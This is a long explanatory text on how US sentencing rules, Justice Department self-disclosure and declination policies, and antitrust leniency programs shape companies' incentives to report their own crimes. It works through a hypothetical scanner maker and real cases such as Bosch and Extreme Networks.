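The objection is strongest against laws that make a compliance program a complete defense. Italy, for example, holds a company liable only if it failed to adopt and maintain an effective program. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) rejects exemptions based solely on a program that appears effective. Under Arlen and Kraakman's scheme, a program earns only part of the reduction, and a company that hides what it finds pays more. Courts can check some kinds of monitoring after the fact, for instance by comparing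 a brokerage's call recordings with its telephone records. They are much worse at recognizing a bonus plan that rewards crime, because the same plan also rewards good work. Under the residual sanction, if the scanner maker's bonuses encourage bribery, it pays $40 million for each bribe that comes to light, even when its training and audits satisfy the court.

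## How much does a self-report cut a fine under the US Sentencing Guidelines?

When a federal court convicts a company of a felony or a serious misdemeanor, the judge consults Chapter Eight of the US Sentencing Guidelines, which provides for lower fines if the company runs an effective compliance program, reports itself or cooperates. The judge first sets a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the crime, then adds up points to get a culpability score. The score determines two multipliers, which are applied to the base fine to get a minimum and a maximum. The judge can go outside this range.

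### The base fine

Under the rules in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the base fine is the largest of three amounts. The first is the company's gain, which is its extra pre-tax profit from the crime, including money saved by skipping a required test. The second is the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The third comes from a table and rises with the offense level, a number that measures how serious the crime was. Special instructions modify this calculation for bribery and price-fixing.

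The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the base fines in the table to catch up with inflation since 2014. The base fine for offense level 29 rose from $15 million to $20 million, which is the amount for level 30 in the old table. The new amounts apply only to crimes committed on or after November 1, 2026, so judges will keep using the old table for years.

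### The culpability score

Every company starts with 5 points. The judge adds more if senior people took part in the offense, condoned it or were willfully ignorant of it, or if managers widely tolerated it. The increase is 5 points in a company with at least 5,000 employees, 4 with at least 1,000 and 3 with at least 200. If only a middle manager was involved, the judge adds 2 points in a company with 50 or more employees and 1 point in a company with 10 to 49.

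Suppose the scanner maker has 600 employees. The sales manager who approved the bribe is senior enough that his involvement adds 2 points, bringing the score to 7. If the company's head of sales also knew about the payments and let them continue, the judge adds 3 points instead of 2, and the score is 8. On the same facts, a company with 5,000 employees would score 10. The U.S. Sentencing Commission justifies the difference partly by arguing that crime by professional managers of a large organization is more of a breach of trust.

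An executive counts as willfully ignorant if he failed to investigate despite knowing of circumstances that would have led a reasonable person to do so. This rule partly answers Arlen's worry that companies will choose not to look. It doesn't cover a company that never pays anyone to read expense claims, because no warning signs reach its executives.

The judge adds 1 or 2 points for similar misconduct in the past ten years, and 1 or 2 for violating a court order or the terms of probation. Obstructing justice adds 3 points, but only if someone did it on the company's behalf. The company would not get those points if a manager hid the bribe from his own head office.

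For scores from 1 to 10, the minimum multiplier is a fifth of the score and the maximum is twice the minimum. For example, a score of 8 gives multipliers of 1.60 and 3.20. Scores above 10 have the same multipliers as 10, and a score of zero or less gives 0.05 and 0.20. In price-fixing cases, the multipliers have a floor.

### What a report earns

A company gets 1 point off for clearly accepting responsibility, which usually means pleading guilty before trial and admitting what happened. It gets 2 points off if it also cooperated fully with the investigation, and 5 if it did both and reported the offense itself. A company can receive only one of these credits, so 5 points is the most it can earn this way.

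The company must report the offense within a reasonably prompt time after learning of it, and before there is an imminent threat of disclosure or of a government investigation. The guidelines set no deadline in days. A report made the week before a newspaper runs the story would probably be too late. The company itself must direct the report, so it gets no credit if an employee goes to the authorities on her own. Unlike the Justice Department's own policy, the guidelines also accept a report to a federal or state regulator with jurisdiction.

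Cooperation has to begin at essentially the same time as the company is officially told of a criminal investigation. The main test of cooperation is whether the company has given investigators enough information to establish the extent of the crime and identify the people responsible. If the scanner maker's manager refuses to talk, the company can still get full credit for its own efforts.

With a base fine of $20 million and a score of 8 before credit, the fines are:

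| What the company did | Score | Multipliers | Fine range | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns credit | 8 | 1.60–3.20 | $32–64 million | none |
| Accepted responsibility | 7 | 1.40–2.80 | $28–56 million | 12.5% |
| Also cooperated | 6 | 1.20–2.40 | $24–48 million | 25% |
| Also reported promptly | 3 | 0.60–1.20 | $12–24 million | 62.5% |

The last two rows show that reporting halves the fine for a company that expects to cooperate if it gets caught. The ranges are wide, though, and the most a company could pay after reporting, $24 million, is also the least it could pay after only cooperating. The actual saving depends on where in the range the judge sets the fine.

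The government can also ask the judge to set a fine below the range if the company gave substantial help in a case against an outsider, such as a rival that paid the same consultant. Evidence against the company's own staff does not count toward this reduction.

### The credit for a compliance program

A company that had an effective compliance program at the time of the crime can get another 3 points taken off its score. The program must include written standards, training, audits, discipline, board oversight and a way for employees to report crimes without fear of retaliation. It can still count as effective even though it failed to prevent the crime.

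The company loses these points if it unreasonably delays reporting an offense it has found. It may take a reasonable time to investigate first, and it need not report if it reasonably concluded that nobody had committed a crime. Under Chapter Eight, a company that found a bribe and hid it has the same score as a company that had no program, whereas under Arlen and Kraakman's multi-tier scheme it would still pay less than one that had never looked.

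Senior involvement normally rules out the program credit as well. If only a middle manager such as the sales manager took part, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective, but the company can try to prove otherwise. Since 2010, neither rule has applied if the head of compliance reports directly to the board, the program caught the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, the company reported promptly, and nobody running the program was involved.

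Because of this exception, a report can lower some companies' scores by more than 5 points. Suppose the scanner maker's compliance officer has direct access to the board, and the company reports the bribe soon after she finds it. Its score falls by 5 points for the report and 3 for the program, from 8 to zero, and its fine is between $1 million and $4 million. If it keeps quiet, gets caught and cooperates, it pays at least $24 million.

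### Is the discount large enough?

By Kaplow and Shavell's 1 − p rule, a 62.5 percent discount is enough to make reporting worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least 37.5 percent. But a company that stays silent can still cooperate once it is caught, which cuts its fine by a quarter, so reporting pays only if the chance of detection is at least 50 percent. At the scanner maker's original 20 percent chance of detection, the expected fine at the bottom of the range is $4.8 million for silence, against $12 million for reporting. If the compliance officer's file has raised that chance to 80 percent, as in the earlier example of a company that had already found its bribe, the expected fine for silence rises to $19.2 million, and reporting is cheaper.

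The credit is a fixed number of points, so it reduces a low score by a larger share than a high one. The next table uses the same $20 million base fine and the bottom of each fine range, and assumes no credit for a compliance program.

| Score before credit | Caught, then cooperates | Reports promptly | Chance of detection at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $12 million | $1 million | 8% |
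| 6 | $16 million | $4 million | 25% |
| 7 | $20 million | $8 million | 40% |
| 8 | $24 million | $12 million | 50% |
| 9 | $28 million | $16 million | 57% |
| 10 | $32 million | $20 million | 63% |

A company whose managers had no part in the crime has good reason to report it even if it will probably never be caught, but a company with 5,000 employees and a guilty executive has good reason to report only if it thinks detection is more likely than not. Arlen argues on these grounds that the guidelines give companies too little incentive to detect crimes, report them and cooperate. She says the incentives fall furthest short when managers of large firms commit the crime, which is where internal investigation matters most. She thinks this may partly explain why the Justice Department created a different set of incentives.

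These figures also overstate the benefit of reporting, because the credit reduces only the fine. The judge must add any gain from the crime that the company has not already given up through restitution or other remedies. If the $20 million base fine is the scanner maker's profit from the contract, and it has repaid none of it, reporting costs at least $32 million in total and getting caught costs at least $44 million. Reporting would then pay only if the chance of detection were above 73 percent. With the program credit, the totals would be $21 million and $44 million, and the threshold would drop to 48 percent.

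### Who receives the credit

Almost no sentenced company gets either of the larger credits. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted 110 organizations sentenced in fiscal 2025, and judges applied the fine rules to 36 of them. None of the 36 received credit for self-reporting. Fifteen received credit for cooperating, 14 only for accepting responsibility, and 7 received no credit. One had an effective compliance program. Environmental crimes, which made up 37 percent of all cases, fall outside the fine formula, so judges set those fines under general sentencing law.

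Credit for compliance programs has been similarly rare over a longer period. Of the 4,946 organizations sentenced from fiscal 1992 through 2021, 11 received it, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022). Nearly 90 percent had no program, and the Commission infers that lacking one may contribute to prosecution. Size may also explain some of this. Public Citizen's *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* notes that about 70 percent of these organizations had fewer than 50 employees and about 6 percent had 1,000 or more. Large companies more often receive deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, which keep them out of these statistics.

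A judge can give the credit only to a convicted company, and companies that report themselves are seldom convicted, so the zero does not mean that companies don't report. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Double Standard in the Sentencing Guidelines*, Byars reads the Justice Department's policy as offering either a declination or a non-prosecution agreement to any organization that comes forward. Companies with good compliance programs also tend not to reach sentencing, because prosecutors take the program into account.

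It is hard to tell from sentencing data whether a self-disclosure program brings in almost a third of offenders or almost none. Suppose 100 companies pay bribes and 30 of them report themselves. Prosecutors charge one of the 30 and convict 14 of the 70 that kept quiet. Judges then sentence 15 companies, of which one, or 7 percent, reported itself. If instead only one company reports, and prosecutors charge it and convict 20 of the other 99, the share is 1 of 21, or 5 percent.

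The companies that report and are convicted anyway are also likely to be the worst cases, with guilty executives and high culpability scores. Subtracting 5 points takes the smallest share off the fine in those cases. For most other companies, the guidelines matter because prosecutors use the fine range to set settlement amounts, as they did with General Cable and Embraer.

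## When will the Justice Department decline to charge a company that reports itself?

Since March 2026, the Justice Department has promised not to charge a company that reports its own crime in time, cooperates fully and fixes the cause, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company still has to give up its profits from the crime, but it pays no criminal fine, so its guideline fine range no longer matters. The offer began in 2016 as a trial for foreign bribery only, and the department has since made it broader and firmer.

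### Ten years of revisions

The percentages in this table are reductions from the low end of the guideline fine range.

| Version | Crimes covered | Declination for a company that reports | Largest discount if it reports but gets no declination | Largest discount if it only cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Foreign bribery | Possible | 50% | 25% |
| November 2017 | Foreign bribery | Presumed | 50% | 25% |
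| January 2023 | All Criminal Division cases | Presumed | 75% | 50% |
| May 2025 | All Criminal Division cases | Promised | 75% | 50% |
| March 2026 | All corporate crime except antitrust | Promised | 75% | 50% |

Under the 2016 pilot, prosecutors could refuse a declination if executives had taken part in the misconduct, if the profit from it was large for a company of that size, or if the company had offended before. In 2017 the department made the pilot permanent and wrote it into its manual for prosecutors. Andrews and colleagues point out a flaw in these early versions. A repeat offender that reported itself could get at most 25 percent off its fine, the same discount it could get by keeping quiet and cooperating once caught.

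Under the 2023 version, companies with aggravating circumstances could get a declination only if they reported "immediately", already had an effective compliance program, and cooperated and fixed the problem to an "extraordinary" degree. The department did not define either term. In August 2024 it started a whistleblower awards program and gave companies 120 days to report after an employee raised a concern internally.

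In May 2025 the Criminal Division replaced its presumption that it would decline to charge a qualifying company with a promise to decline. It also created the near-miss category, for companies that report in good faith but fall short of a condition, and narrowed its definition of a repeat offender. Under instructions from 2022, prosecutors were to consider criminal settlements from the previous ten years and civil ones from the previous five, anywhere in the corporate family. From 2025, only a criminal case from the previous five years counted, and only if it involved similar misconduct by the same entity. The 2026 policy is stricter than the 2025 one because it counts any criminal case from the previous five years, as well as any case about similar misconduct, however old.

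The main change in 2026 was that the policy replaced the separate policies of the department's divisions and of local US attorneys. The law firm Paul Weiss thinks the replaced policies include a program that the US attorney in Manhattan had issued two weeks earlier. Companies that break export controls or sanctions gained the most. In 2025, the department's policy for such crimes presumed only a non-prosecution agreement, so prosecutors had to use their discretion to decline to charge the research association USRA.

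### Part I: the conditions for a declination

The 2026 policy has three parts. Part I sets four conditions for declining to charge a company: voluntary self-disclosure, full cooperation, timely repair of whatever allowed the crime, and no aggravating circumstances.

Davis Polk lists six tests for the disclosure. The scanner maker from the earlier sections would have to report its bribe in good faith to the appropriate part of the Justice Department. The department must not already know of the bribe, and the company must not already have a duty to report it to the department. The company must also report before a leak or an investigation is imminent, and within a "reasonably prompt" time after learning of the bribe.

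A report made only to a federal regulator, a state government or a civil enforcement agency generally does not qualify, though prosecutors can make an exception if the company acted in good faith, or count the report toward cooperation. A company that reports in good faith to the wrong office within the Justice Department still gets credit.

The policy makes an exception for whistleblower reports. Suppose a bookkeeper notices the payments and tells both her employer and the Justice Department. Although the department already knows of the bribe, the scanner maker can still earn a declination if it reports as soon as reasonably practicable and no later than 120 days after hearing from her. The 2025 version required only that the company report within 120 days.

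To cooperate fully, a company must preserve and hand over all relevant facts and all evidence that legal privilege does not protect. Prosecutors may also ask it to delay interviewing a witness until they have interviewed that witness themselves. They must consider the company's size and finances when they judge its efforts, so a company of 600 people need not do as much as a multinational.

Repair means finding the root cause, disciplining those responsible and running an effective compliance program. The company must also repay all its profits from the crime and compensate any victims. In December 2026 the department issued guidance on judging compliance programs at companies that develop or use advanced AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026).

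The aggravating circumstances are the seriousness of the offense, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was within the company, the severity of the harm, and earlier crimes. Davis Polk notes that the list no longer includes the involvement of senior executives. General Cable did not receive a declination in 2016 because of that factor. The change matters to a board that reports before it knows whether senior executives were involved. Still, a prosecutor could describe a scheme run from head office as egregious or pervasive, so the change removes less risk than it seems. Prosecutors can also decline to charge a company despite aggravating circumstances, after weighing them against its report, cooperation and remediation.

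Under another new rule, prosecutors must tell a company as soon as practicable whether its report qualifies. Companies used to wait for that decision, often until the end of the investigation, and they still get it only after they have reported the misconduct.

### Parts II and III: falling short

Part II covers companies whose disclosure was a near miss and companies whose disclosure qualified but whose aggravating circumstances call for a criminal resolution. Both receive a non-prosecution agreement if they cooperated fully and fixed the cause, unless the aggravating circumstances are multiple or particularly egregious. The agreement lasts less than three years and imposes no outside monitor, and the fine is 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the guideline range. The 2025 version gave every such company a 75 percent reduction.

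In all other cases, Part III leaves the outcome to prosecutors, who may take no more than 50 percent off the fine.

Suppose the scanner maker, with its culpability score of 8, reports the bribe the day after prosecutors learn of it from someone else. It gets guideline credit for cooperating but not for reporting, so its range starts at $24 million. Because it counts as a near miss, it pays between $6 million and $12 million. If it had said nothing and cooperated perfectly once caught, its lowest possible fine would have been $12 million, the same as the highest fine for the near miss.

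A company that fails to report voluntarily and on time is unlikely to get the full 50 percent discount. Andrews and colleagues found that no such company got it when settling a foreign-bribery case under the 2023 policy. The aviation company AAR and the chemicals maker Albemarle, which both reported too late, each got 45 percent and might now count as near misses.

Although the department has made reporting safer since 2016, its larger discount for cooperation weakens the reason to report. Suppose again that the scanner maker's profit from the bribe was $20 million. If it reports and receives a declination, it pays $20 million. If it keeps quiet and prosecutors catch it, it loses the same profit plus a fine of at least $12 million, for a total of $32 million. Reporting costs less on average if the chance of detection is above 63 percent. Under the 2016 terms, which capped the cooperation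 discount at 25 percent, getting caught would have cost $38 million, so a company that could count on a declination would have gained by reporting at any chance of detection above 53 percent.

These sums leave out the risk of a conviction, which could make reporting worthwhile at a much lower chance of detection.

### Three companies that came forward

The German engineering group Bosch was the first company to avoid prosecution under the 2026 policy, as Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reported in June. From September 2020 to September 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold more than $70 million of small sensors and software to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Bosch made these products outside the United States but with equipment derived from American technology, so it needed a US license to sell them to Huawei and did not have one. According to the Department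 of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, Bosch's compliance staff did not understand the rule well enough to give accurate advice. The company also missed several chances to catch the problem when other firms raised the rule with it.

Bosch reported to the Justice Department and the Commerce Department while its own investigation was still under way. It handed over documents, disciplined staff and added 66 people to its trade compliance team. Prosecutors found no aggravating circumstances.

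The declination required Bosch to give up its $11.4 million profit, and Commerce imposed a civil penalty of $36.2 million. After the two departments offset these sums, Bosch owed about $3.6 million to the Justice Department and $32.5 million to Commerce (Best, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ's National Security Division Issues Its First Corporate Declination*). The criminal case therefore did not increase the total Bosch owed, which was no more than the civil penalty alone.

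Campus Eye Management, an optometry practice in New Jersey, received a declination on July 29. It was the first health-care company to get one under the policy, according to Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*. The case shows that the policy now applies well beyond the multinational companies and foreign officials for which the department designed its original pilot.

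Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, reported itself too late. Between 2018 and 2022, its Russian subsidiary filled 11 orders for a Moscow factory that makes anti-aircraft missiles and belongs to a sanctioned company. Employees in Russia hid the customer's identity from the compliance staff by naming a different buyer. The compliance staff could still have noticed, because seven orders listed the missile maker's email addresses or its Moscow office, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685* (2026), a summary of the Treasury Department's parallel case.

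Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) gives the sequence of events. A whistleblower alerted Extreme in April 2022, and the company investigated with outside lawyers. Several months later it received further allegations and reopened the inquiry. In October, while that inquiry was still open, a journalist contacted the company with evidence that the employees might have acted deliberately. Extreme reported to the Justice Department days before the article appeared. Even if the 120-day rule had existed then, it would not have helped Extreme if the clock had started with the April report, because at least five months had passed.

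Prosecutors concluded that Extreme had reported only because publication was imminent, which ruled out a declination. They instead gave it a near-miss agreement in October 2026 because it had cooperated fully, closed the Russian subsidiary and investigated in good faith before the journalist called. The misconduct also involved only a small group of employees and less than $500,000 in sales. The agreement runs for three years, although the policy calls for a shorter term.

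Extreme paid a fine of $487,861 and forfeited the same amount. The Treasury Department imposed a penalty of $1,529,685 but counted the criminal fine toward it, so $1,041,824 remained due. The total was about $2 million, more than four times the sales involved. Bosch paid half the value of its sales, or about three times its profit.

The timing of the two reports does not explain this difference. Treasury treated Extreme's report as voluntary, though the Justice Department did not, and halved the starting penalty for that reason. But it began from a statutory maximum of $377,700 for each of nine violations, a large amount for small orders. In both cases, most of the cost came from the civil agency, which applied its own rules.

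### Civil claims and the British offer

Much health-care fraud never becomes a criminal case. The government can instead sue under the False Claims Act, a civil law that lets it recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly bills it falsely. In October 2026 the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services started a pilot for health-care organizations that report their own violations of this law. These organizations may pay less than half of what they would normally owe (Appel, 2026, *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations*).

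Law360's *Healthcare Cos. Face Tough Choices In DOJ Fraud Campaign* describes how the recent changes force companies to judge whether a violation is civil, criminal or both. For example, if a clinic finds false bills, treats them as an innocent mistake and reports them only to a civil agency, it may lose the chance of a declination if prosecutors later find that someone meant to cheat.

Under April 2025 guidance from Britain's Serious Fraud Office, a company that reports promptly and cooperates fully can expect an invitation to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, barring exceptional circumstances. This offer is weaker than a declination because a judge must approve the agreement and the company usually pays a penalty.

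### Too generous, or too uncertain?

Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a company with excellent monitoring should pay a residual sanction. Their argument supports the objection that declinations are too generous, because Part I imposes no such sanction and the company only gives back what it gained. If the scanner maker were sure of finding and reporting every bribe first, it would lose little by tolerating bribery except its lawyers' fees and the cost of repairs. The main deterrent is the chance that someone else will report first.

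Bosch's declination is weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat a deliberate crime. An export violation is a crime only if it is willful, and Bosch told prosecutors that its mistakes were not. If Bosch was right, they gave up a case they might well have lost. Best and colleagues warn that worse facts could lead to a different result. The case still looks like a good example for critics, because the sales lasted four years and went to one of the Chinese companies that most concern the US government. Best and colleagues stress that the sales were part of normal business, whereas an earlier export declination, in 2024, involved a single employee who had deceived the company. However, Bosch lost far more than its profit once Commerce had imposed its penalty.

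The objection is stronger when no civil agency can add its own penalty. For instance, if the scanner maker has no shares or bonds registered in the United States, the SEC normally cannot fine it for the bribe, and the company might have to do little more than repay the profit.

Companies and their lawyers complain more about uncertainty, especially about what counts as reasonably prompt. *What the Enforcement Record Says About 'Timely' Disclosure* (Gaskin, 2026) reviews nearly two dozen cases from the past decade. In nine, the company got credit for a timely report, but the official documents gave a measurable period in only two. One company reported within three months of spotting possible misconduct and within hours of confirming it. The other reported within two weeks of its board learning of the problem. None of the documents explained when the reporting period begins.

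In 2023 a Justice Department official said that most companies that reported within about six months had been on time, and Albemarle's delay of about nine months was too long. A company can also lose credit for reasons other than delay. Gaskin writes that Walmart reported misconduct in Brazil, China and India before the government knew of it, but got no credit because investigators were already looking into related conduct in Mexico.

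The department's reorganization adds to the doubt. In 2026 it created a division to prosecute fraud. An October memorandum tells the division's prosecutors to follow the department-wide policies on companies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. But it also contains a new list of factors they must give "great weight", including whether the case involves a government program or a threat to national security, as Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports. Lawyers at Gibson Dunn, writing in Law360's *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves, And What It Doesn't*, think overlapping responsibilities could lead to parallel investigations by prosecutors who disagree.

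Both complaints can be right, since one is about how much a qualifying company pays and the other is about who qualifies. The scanner maker's figures suggest when uncertainty about qualifying would affect the decision to report. The company would pay $20 million with a declination, about $29 million under a typical near-miss agreement, and at least $32 million if it stayed silent and was caught. If the chance of detection is 80 percent, silence costs $25.6 million on average, so reporting is the cheaper choice if the company has at least a 38 percent chance of a declination. If the chance of detection is 70 percent, it needs a 73 percent chance of a declination, and vague deadlines could easily deter it from reporting.

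The department could reassure such a company by setting a deadline in days, without offering a larger discount. It set one for whistleblower cases in 2025, but in 2026 it added the phrase "as soon as reasonably practicable," which allowed prosecutors to reject a report made on day 100.

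## Why does antitrust leniency go to the first to confess, and does it work?

The Justice Department's general policy can spare every company that qualifies, but its Antitrust Division gives leniency to only one member of each cartel (a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers). The first member to confess and meet the conditions avoids criminal charges and fines. A company that arrives a few hours later usually has to plead guilty and hope for a smaller fine. *A Matter of Trust*, a speech by Powers, then a senior official of the division, describes two sellers of canned fish that missed out on leniency. A court fined StarKist $100 million, the statutory maximum. Bumble Bee was fined $25 million because it could not afford more, and a jury convicted its former chief executive. Leniency would have spared either company its fine and protected its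 employees from charges.

### From a weak offer to a strong one

In April 1978, John Shenefield, then head of the Antitrust Division, announced its first leniency policy to a meeting of company lawyers, who laughed nervously when they realized he was serious (Competition Policy International, *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy*, 2019). A company could escape prosecution if it confessed before an investigation began, but prosecutors could still refuse leniency. Hammond, the division's director of criminal enforcement, reported in a 2004 speech, *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program*, that the policy drew one application a year and exposed no international cartels.

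In 1993 the division made leniency automatic for a company that met the conditions before any investigation had begun, and let companies apply after one had started. If a company qualified for automatic leniency, so did all its directors, officers and employees who confessed and cooperated. By 2004 the application rate had risen nearly twentyfold.

This required prosecutors to give up much of their discretion. Hammond (2000), in *Detecting And Deterring Cartel Activity Through An Effective Leniency Program*, admits that the division would have preferred to prosecute some of the companies it let off. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, also moved toward certainty. Its 1996 program left the size of the reduction uncertain and attracted few reports. In 2002 the Commission made full immunity almost automatic for the first company to report, and the rate of applications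 rose about tenfold, according to Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*. Fines were rising in both the United States and Europe in those years, so greater certainty cannot explain all of the increase.

The division's best-known early success was breaking up a worldwide vitamin cartel. The French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed and paid no fine, while its partners Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF paid $500 million and $225 million. Roche had already passed up a chance to cooperate. In 1997 it pleaded guilty to fixing the price of citric acid and paid $14 million. Prosecutors told it they were also investigating vitamins, but its executives denied everything and went on leading the cartel.

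### The conditions today

The Department of Justice's manual chapter on criminal antitrust cases, *7-3.000*, sets out two kinds of leniency for companies. Type A is for a company that reports before the Antitrust Division has opened an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. Its current employees are safe from prosecution if they cooperate. Type B is for a company that reports later, if the division does not yet have enough evidence to convict it and leniency would not be unfair to others. The division can choose whether to protect that company's employees.

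Either way, the company itself must confess, cooperate throughout, do its best to compensate the victims and improve its compliance program. It does not qualify if it forced anyone to join the cartel or was clearly its leader.

A company can apply for leniency before it finishes its own investigation. Its lawyer can ask for a marker, which holds the company's place in line while it gathers the facts. While one company has a marker, no other member of the cartel can get one.

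Before April 2022, a company that discovered its part in a cartel only had to end its involvement promptly, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. Now it must report promptly, though the division sets no deadline. Hunton's *DOJ Revises Leniency Program FAQs* notes that the applicant has to prove it reported quickly enough, given the facts and the company's size and complexity. The new requirement restores some of the discretion that Hammond blamed for the failure of the 1978 policy. Powers was urging companies to ask for a marker at the first hint of a cartel even before the rule changed.

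A confession is also safer if the authority has a record of keeping its promises. Powers says the division has revoked a company's conditional leniency only once, for the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen.

### How each company comes to fear the other

Suppose the scanner maker and one rival have been fixing prices, and each expects another $60 million of profit if the cartel continues. If both keep quiet, the authority has a 20 percent chance of catching them, and each would then pay $100 million. Silence is therefore worth $40 million to each on average. If only one reports, it pays nothing and the other pays $100 million. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each loses $50 million on average. The table gives the scanner maker's results, and the rival faces the same choice.

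| | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner maker stays silent | +$40 million | −$100 million |
| Scanner maker reports | $0 | −$50 million |

If the scanner maker fully trusts its rival, it stays silent, because $40 million is better than nothing. If it is sure the rival will report, it reports too, because losing $50 million is better than losing $100 million. Silence has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that the rival reports is below 44 percent. The rival makes the same estimate about the scanner maker, so each may confess because it suspects the other is getting nervous, even if both would prefer to keep colluding.

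Hammond asks his audience to imagine that a cartel of five calls an emergency meeting and only four members arrive. The fifth may have changed his mind, gone to the authorities or missed his plane, and the other four have to decide what to do before they find out which.

News of an investigation makes it harder for the companies to trust each other. If the chance of detection rises to 50 percent, silence is worth only $10 million even if both companies keep quiet. The scanner maker should then report if it thinks there is more than a 17 percent chance that its rival will.

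Immunity for both companies would remove this pressure. The scanner maker would have no reason to go first, because it could confess the day after its rival and lose nothing. A smaller reward for the second company also weakens the pressure. If that company gets half off its sanction, the 44 percent threshold rises to 62 percent. European authorities accept this weaker incentive because a second witness can strengthen their case, and American prosecutors also give some credit to companies that cooperate late. In October 2025 Britain widened the gap between the first company and the rest. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* (2026) explains that only the first company to claim a marker before an investigation begins can now be sure of avoiding penalties, prosecution and exclusion from public contracts.

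### The customers' lawsuits

Customers who overpaid can sue in American courts for three times their loss. Each cartel member is liable for the whole sum, including what its rivals' customers lost, so a company that escaped prosecution by confessing could still be ruined by lawsuits. In 2004 Congress passed the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA) to address this. A company with leniency now owes only the actual losses on its own sales, plus legal costs and interest, and the other members remain liable for the rest. To qualify, the company must also help the customers who are suing (Clifford Chance, 2022). The same act increased the maximum prison term for price-fixing from three years to ten.

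Suppose the scanner maker and its rival have each overcharged their customers by $50 million. Total damages are then $300 million, which they would split equally without ACPERA. With ACPERA, the company that wins leniency pays $50 million and the other pays $250 million. The next table adds these damages to the earlier figures.

| Scanner maker's result | Without ACPERA | With ACPERA |
|---|---|---|
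| Both stay silent | +$10 million | +$10 million |
| Only the scanner maker reports | −$150 million | −$50 million |
| Only the rival reports | −$250 million | −$350 million |
| Both hurry to report | −$200 million | −$200 million |
| Chance of the rival reporting above which it pays to report | 76% | 29% |

Under ACPERA, a suspicion of betrayal is enough for the scanner maker to confess, whereas without the act it would need to be fairly sure. The customers can still claim $300 million in total, because the act moves the burden from the company that confesses to the one that does not. The act doesn't affect lawsuits in other countries, where a company that sold scanners may face separate claims.

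### Which cartels survive

In both tables, two companies that trust each other still do better by staying silent. Economists have therefore tried to work out which cartels leniency can break up.

A cartel cannot sue a member that breaks the agreement, so it lasts only if each member gains at least as much from keeping to the agreed price as from secretly undercutting it. Let V be the profit a company expects if the cartel continues, D the profit it can make by undercutting before the others respond, and pF its expected sanction. Without leniency, a company that undercuts the others can still be punished for its earlier part in the cartel. It therefore keeps to the agreed price if V − pF is at least D − pF, that is, if V is at least D.

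With leniency, the company can undercut the others and report them at the same time. It then faces only the reduced sanction r, so it stays in the cartel only if V − pF is at least D − r. With full immunity, r is zero, so V must be at least D + pF.

If undercutting would earn the scanner maker $30 million and pF is $20 million, the cartel holds when V is at least $30 million without leniency, or at least $50 million with it. (These figures leave out the lawsuits.) Leniency therefore breaks up cartels worth between $30 million and $50 million to each member, but not more profitable ones like the scanner makers', which is worth $60 million to each. Raising the fine or the chance of detection widens the range of cartels that leniency can break up, which is why Hammond lists severe sanctions and fear of detection among the prerequisites for a successful program.

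Motta and Polo's *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (2003) could not show this effect, although it was the first model to treat cartels as lasting relationships that leniency might disturb. Spagnolo explains that the model assumed a company that cheated on its cartel could no longer report it or be punished for it, so leniency mattered only once an investigation had begun. Leniency reduced fines, which encouraged cartels, but it also made prosecutions cheaper, so an authority with a fixed budget could spend more on looking for other cartels. The second effect was usually larger. The model also gave no reason to favor the first company to report, which Spagnolo attributes to the same assumption.

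Harrington's *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (2008) let the strength of the authority's case vary over time. Members could then expect to use leniency if the case against them became strong, which made joining a cartel less risky. Giving leniency only to the first company limits this problem, because each member knows that the others will also be trying to confess first. Refusing leniency once the evidence is strong, as the Type B rules do, limits it further.

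### When leniency holds a cartel together

Leniency can also give a cartel a cheap way to punish members who undercut the agreed price. Without it, the rival could hardly threaten to report the scanner maker for undercutting, because the rival would have to pay $100 million itself. With full immunity, it can report at little cost. If the scanner maker undercuts and the rival then reports first, the scanner maker gains $30 million but loses $100 million, so it may decide to keep to the agreed price.

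Spagnolo points out that in many public tenders, the scanner maker could not protect itself by reporting as soon as it undercut its partners. Procurement rules often require the buyer to rerun a tender if it learns that the bidders rigged it, so a company that underbids its partners and reports them loses the contract it has just won. In such markets, leniency can sustain a bid-rigging ring that would otherwise have no way to enforce its agreement. Buccirossi and Spagnolo found a similar danger with bribery. Whoever performs first, the official or the company, can threaten to confess unless the other keeps its side of the deal.

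Their remedy is to pay the first party that reports. If a member profits from reporting, the others won't believe its promise to keep quiet as long as they obey. A reward also raises the profit a cartel needs to survive. If the scanner maker could collect $15 million for reporting, V would have to be at least $65 million, and its $60 million cartel would collapse. The reward must be smaller than the fines on the other members, because otherwise cartel members could take turns reporting one another and share the proceeds.

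### Has it reduced the number of cartels?

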